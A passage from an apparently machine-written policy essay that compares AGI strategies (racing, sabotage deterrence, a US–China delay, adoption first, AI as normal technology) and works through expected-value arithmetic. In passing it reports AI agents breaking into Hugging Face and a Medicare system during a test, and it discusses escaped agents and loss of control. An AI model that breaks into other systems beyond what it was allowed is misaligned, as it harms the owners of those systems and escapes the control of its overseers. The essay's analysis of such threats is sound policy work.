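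Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order an AGI preparedness report, modelled partly on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It would cover how Europe could benefit from AGI without losing its independence, how institutions and societies could adapt, and how Europe could contribute to international stability. Such a report could bring scattered policies together, but it would not give anyone emergency powers or set up an emergency contact. Europe could start now on a short playbook for losing access to an American model, listing the hospitals, banks and agencies that depend on each model and what they would use instead.

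The EU is ahead of the United States on incident reporting. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. This is a better starting point than an email to a public mailbox, but it doesn't cover breaches that developers fail to notice. Germany has established its own AI Security Institute, according to LawAI.

Britain's AI Security Institute has experience testing the leading American models before release, which most other countries lack. The government's emergency planning also reportedly covers AI, which should make it easier for the institute's specialists to work with the officials who handle blackouts and epidemics. But early access to Fable did not protect British users from the shutdown, and Britain would need its own substitutes for any American model that its essential services rely on.

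### A channel between Washington and Beijing

China's national emergency planning reportedly covers AI. Including AI in a general emergency plan can give local officials a known chain of command, which American players in RAND's exercises often wanted. Those officials might still be unable to identify an escaped agent or shut down a company's model, and none of the 2026 episodes tested whether they could.

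In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have suspected an American attack, and a prompt message explaining the accident could have prevented a confrontation. But Washington can send such a message only if it knows what happened. OpenAI took days to connect its test with the Hugging Face break-in and 54 days to find the Medicare breach. For much of that time, American officials could honestly have denied knowing about an attack by an American company's agents.

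Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust the next denial. So American officials should be able to say they do not know yet, and use the channel to ask for technical details they can immediately pass to AI companies. The two governments could also agree in advance which records, such as an agent's activity logs, they would share to show that an intrusion was an accident.

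## When is it better to commit to one strategy than to hedge?

Washington and Beijing can set up a channel for AI incidents without deciding whether to race, slow down together or threaten each other's data centres. Most of the preparations described so far share the advantage of leaving that choice open. Some people think governments should make it now.

The case for hedging assumes that different futures require different government strategies, that nobody can give reliable odds for those futures, that the government has the resources to hedge, and that it will have time to switch once it is clearer which future is coming. If one strategy suited every future, or good evidence overwhelmingly favoured one future, there would be little reason to hedge. Even under real uncertainty, hedging fails if it takes too many resources or the switch comes too late.

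Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, defend a version of hedging. They see a real possibility that AI will, within ten years, change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and they consider its risks and benefits deeply uncertain. They also argue that AI's military uses mean it will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build. They would therefore avoid heavy regulation now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later.

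Rules written too early can quickly become outdated. Winter and Bullock cite a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model.

Their case for spending goes too far, however. They argue that a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify almost any cost, but the same reasoning would justify nearly every programme, including two that compete for the same few experts. They also accept that preparation would no longer be enough if dire risks were already appearing. Some advocates of committing immediately think that governments will not recognise in time that this has happened.

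### Racing for a narrow lead

President Trump made a brief case for racing in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). Others want a group of countries to win. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay that opposes the idea, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic on a coalition of democracies seeking "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to take over AGI development. As Winter and Bullock describe his proposal, the government would bar private companies from the most advanced work and put trillions of dollars into a state project, perhaps from 2027 or 2028.

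The argument depends on a small lead growing into a large one. Delaney suggests that the first country to automate AI research could use its improving systems to interfere with its rivals' AI and build an economic and then a military advantage that nobody could match. By then, a government that had hedged could not catch up by switching to racing.

Even a very large lead might not give a country power over a rival with nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks an attempt to disable every launcher could leave dozens of warheads usable. The evidence that leads will grow is also mixed. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that AI is starting to speed up AI research, but Chinese companies still seem to be only months behind.

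The winner of an AGI race also has to keep control of what it builds. *The Hopium Wars* argues that if the United States fights China in such a race, "the only winners will be machines". Root (2026) models the race mathematically in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. The case for racing is therefore strongest for someone who thinks AI will be both decisive and controllable.

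### Threatening to sabotage rival projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country racing to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the technology. They expect those rivals to threaten sabotage, from cyberattacks that covertly degrade a model's training to physical strikes on data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe the AI superpowers are already in it.

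Under the proposal, governments would keep the standoff stable by making clear how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough of what happens inside. They would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and make more chips at home. These last two measures could be part of a hedge, but the deterrent is a commitment because it works only if rivals believe the threat.

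Michael Mazarr of RAND objects to the deterrent in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. There is no obvious point at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could also block the attack. Mazarr worries most that each side would watch the other so nervously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

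Delaney collects possible answers to several of these objections. Ambiguous threats can deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility still makes it more careful. A country could start with small acts of sabotage to show where its limits are, leaving time to negotiate. And the computing power for advanced AI is still concentrated in a few places, which makes it fairly easy to damage. These answers address the missing threshold better than the risk of misunderstanding, since the victim of a small act of sabotage might mistake it for the start of a large attack.

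Delaney also gives rough odds that the theory works, assuming the United States leads in AI. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence at 70%. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the threat works. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they imply that a dangerous confrontation is about two-thirds as likely as the threat working.

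A supporter of this strategy might even want AI companies to stop short of the strongest possible security. Delaney explains that rivals could then see what the companies were doing and sabotage it with cyberattacks instead of missiles. Someone who wanted to race would harden the data centres. A government cannot get the full benefit of both policies, so it is hard to hedge between them.

### Delaying superintelligence by agreement

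AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, "Plan A", in which the United States and China slow down AI development together. The project thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and wants the two governments to delay it until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the project, discusses the plan on the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries would sign a verified deal to ban runaway improvement by AI systems. They would then spend a cautious decade learning to control AI, while spreading its power widely and keeping the process reversible.

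Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would force AI companies to be more open and would spread power among more companies and countries. Life would still change quickly. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and in the scenario only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

Plan A assumes that superintelligence is probably only a few years away and that a government that waited for a crisis would act too late. The worry about time has some support at RAND, whose *Research and Commentary* page lists an essay with a title that contrasts the time nuclear strategists had to adapt with the time AGI will allow. But the argument for acting early does not show that this particular plan would work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime as the plan's linchpin, and nobody yet has the technology to check with confidence that China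 has stopped forbidden research.

Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that a treaty banning frontier AI development had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Plan A asks for less than a ban, and Washington and Beijing have since announced a channel for AI incidents, though that falls far short of limiting research. Delay could also do harm, since powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, as Winter and Bullock point out.

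Plan A resembles hedging in one respect, because it would commit to a delay to allow more time for later choices. The two governments could end the delay early if AI turned out to be easy to control, but they could not go back and sign an agreement if superintelligence had already arrived without one and nobody could control it.

### Putting adoption first

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) expects a long competition in which countries try to spread AI through their economies, and it sets out a national strategy for doing so. It argues that the United States is wrongly preparing for a sprint, which security officials expect to end when one country introduces AGI, probably within a few years.

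A strategy focused on adopting AI assumes that a country gains more by using AI well than by inventing it first. Good historical evidence supports this, and Mazarr reports that Chinese experts also tend to see applications as at least as important as the best models. Adoption takes years, so a government that waits to see whether invention or adoption matters more may fall behind on adoption. Training officials to use AI would probably be worthwhile even during a sprint to build AGI.

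A strategy of widespread AI adoption would fail if the first country to reach AGI could pull far ahead before others had time to use the AI they had. Widespread adoption also gives attackers more targets, so the strategy's supporters have good reason to want secure software and manual backups, although these may slow adoption a little.

### Treating AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to take about as long to have its effect. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says the main effects will come over decades, because organisations have to change before they can get much out of a new capability.

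*AI as Normal Technology*, a policy essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts two premises of the case for hedging. It argues that estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to use and that different futures require very different policies. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, the same restrictions would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. Releasing models openly would spread power but might let a superintelligence loose.

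For that reason they doubt that compromise will work. A government that restricted half of all advanced models could concentrate power and still fail to contain the dangerous ones. This is a strong objection to the premise that the downsides of hedging are tolerable, because those downsides include the harm that one half of a hedge does to the other.

They recommend resilience and list many measures they call "no regret", including early-warning systems, accident reports, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They would also cautiously promote open models and competition while preparing the government to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. So they hedge too, although they start from a different base case.

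*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 update from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues against emergency measures. It considers an intervention more "extraordinary" if it targets harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal government process. It argues that limiting access to AI would gain a few months at most, and that governments would need ever harsher controls to gain more. It compares this with the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which could have held back online banking and which the government eventually abandoned.

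They concede that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cyberspace, that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. A playbook that Congress had approved, with narrow powers and an end date, would lack the third mark of an extraordinary intervention, so they might find it easier to accept than an improvised order.

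Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to catch dangerous behaviour before trusting a system with anything important. The Hugging Face breach is awkward for that argument, because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers during a test. But Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which is the kind of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen. Their *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay arguing, from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. If agents learn to do it, the case for a fast transition will become stronger, but Narayanan and Kapoor would also want to see whether organisations quickly adopt the agents for important work.

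### What the five camps could accept

The table shows what each position depends on. The last two columns are mostly inferences from the arguments, since few of the writers say what would change their minds.

| Position | Main assumption | What would count against it | Preparations its supporters could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | A small lead grows and brings lasting power | Rivals still catch up within months after AI has taken over most research | Protection against theft, intelligence on rivals, a skilled government workforce |
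| Sabotage deterrence | Rivals can see a dangerous project and credibly threaten it | Leading projects move to hidden or well-defended sites | Chip tracking, an emergency channel to Beijing, verification research |
| Delay | Superintelligence is near and a crisis response would come too late | AI does most research for years, but progress stays steady and controllable | Verification research, company reporting, plans for halting a project |
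| Adoption first | Countries gain most by using AI widely | The first country to reach AGI pulls away before others can use theirs | Training, secure software, manual backups |
| Normal technology | Large effects take decades | Organisations quickly hand important work to AI, or attackers overwhelm improved defences | Cyber defence, accident reports, whistleblower protection |

All five camps could probably accept better cyber defence for hospitals and power grids, short reports on serious accidents, and more government expertise. Delaney also recommends verification research to people on both sides of the argument about sabotage. The camps would still disagree about export controls, open models and how much security data centres need.

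Predd and colleagues look for agreement on aims instead. They argue that to benefit from AI, people need both a way of living with it in which humans keep meaningful control over their own affairs and an international security order stable enough to let them build that way of living. Each depends on the other. According to a summary from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, they also see a shared American and Chinese interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed".

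Most camps could accept these aims and still want opposite policies. Someone who wants to race may believe that only an American lead can keep the world stable, while a supporter of Plan A may think that trying to gain one would destroy that stability. The two aims are more useful as questions to ask supporters of racing how people would keep control after a victory, and supporters of delay what would stop a secret project from breaking the agreement.

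### When preparing for a crisis helps to cause it

One objection to this planning is that it may cause the emergency it is meant to prepare for. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the greatest danger comes from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself. If the greatest danger comes from the race, a government that visibly prepares to win could add to it.

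Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. An American crash programme to build AGI could alarm Chinese officials in the same way. Mazarr says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not currently expect their country to fall suddenly and decisively behind. American preparations could change their minds.

A little arithmetic shows how much provocation a government can afford. Suppose a preparation removes a share d of the damage from a crisis but raises the chance of one from p to p′. Leaving aside what it costs, it reduces the expected damage only if

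p′ / p < 1 / (1 − d)

A preparation that halves the damage from a crisis is worth having unless it doubles the chance of one. A preparation that cuts the damage by only a tenth does more harm than good if it raises the chance by more than about 11%. Stocking respirators easily passes this test, but a secret plan to disable Chinese data centres might not, especially if it leaked.

Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and back the promise with openness about their intentions. This could make defensive preparations less alarming, but it would also remove the threat of attack that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on.

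Emergency powers can cause similar trouble at home, since a president may use them simply because they are available. Narayanan and Kapoor ask anyone who wants such powers to say where they would stop. But an unprepared government can be dangerous too. Winter and Bullock warn that officials without the necessary skills may regulate hastily and too harshly, and the order that took Fable offline in June 2026 lends their worry some support.

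### When hedging becomes an excuse

Hedging can also let leaders avoid hard choices. A government that keeps studying its options while AI companies race has in practice chosen to let them, though officials may call this flexibility because nobody had to vote for it.

In their May 2026 update, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that both sides of the AI debate supported transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, but that concrete federal action on these had yet to appear. Congress has since moved closer to passing a few measures. Still, uncertainty about the future is a poor explanation for a government's failure to carry out steps that almost everyone supports. CNAS (2025) argues that uncertainty about AGI does not excuse policymakers from taking precautions before it is too late.

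A government can guard against this by setting a date for the larger decision and a default to follow if the evidence is still unclear by then. For example, it might decide to seek limits on automated AI research if there is no proof by the end of 2027 that companies can control it. Supporters of a race would object to that default and would then have to argue for a different one.

### When commitment wins

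A government should consider committing early if an option will disappear before good evidence arrives. Suppose an agreement to delay superintelligence would cost 20 points and prevent a loss of 200 if the danger is real. If the government waits, it pays the 20 only if a warning comes in time, and otherwise suffers the whole loss. Let w be the chance that a real danger gives a timely warning. Committing now is better if the probability of danger is above

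20 / (20w + 200(1 − w))

Better warning would strengthen the case for waiting. If warnings come in time nine times out of ten, the danger has to be at least 53% likely to justify committing now. If they come in time only half the time, that threshold falls to 18%, or to 33% if the agreement itself has only an even chance of working.

Committing to one strategy can also be better when half an investment yields much less than half the benefit. Protecting half the country's hospitals does a lot of good, but half the computing power needed for a breakthrough may produce no breakthrough. In the earlier payoff table, hedging scored 60 under fast progress, which assumed that partial investment in a race was worth something. If it scored only 20 there, its largest regret would be 60, the same as for racing or adopting widely, and minimizing the largest regret would no longer favor hedging.

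Threats and promises may also need to be firm. Suppose a rival expects to gain 30 points from a crash programme without sabotage and to lose 50 with it. The rival will hold back only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 37.5%. A government that keeps its options open and seems 30% likely to sabotage the programme would alarm the rival without stopping it. A promise not to attack would also do little to reassure the rival if the government was visibly preparing to attack. In both cases, a half-hearted policy could be worse than either a firm threat or a firm commitment to restraint.

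None of these conditions shows which strategy to choose, and a firm commitment to the wrong one can be hard to undo, as Winter and Bullock warn about regulation. A government therefore needs better evidence for a commitment it cannot reverse, such as a strike on a rival's data centres, than for one it can cancel, such as an agreement to slow down.

In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe should limit which strategies leaders may consider, and that they should weigh their own country's interests only within that limit. A government could follow this by committing to rule out, for example, any AI project that its own testers thought they could not shut down, while hedging on everything else. Those who want to race might answer that permanent domination by a rival would also be an irreversible catastrophe. The government would then have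 to decide which of the two dangers its own actions were more likely to cause.
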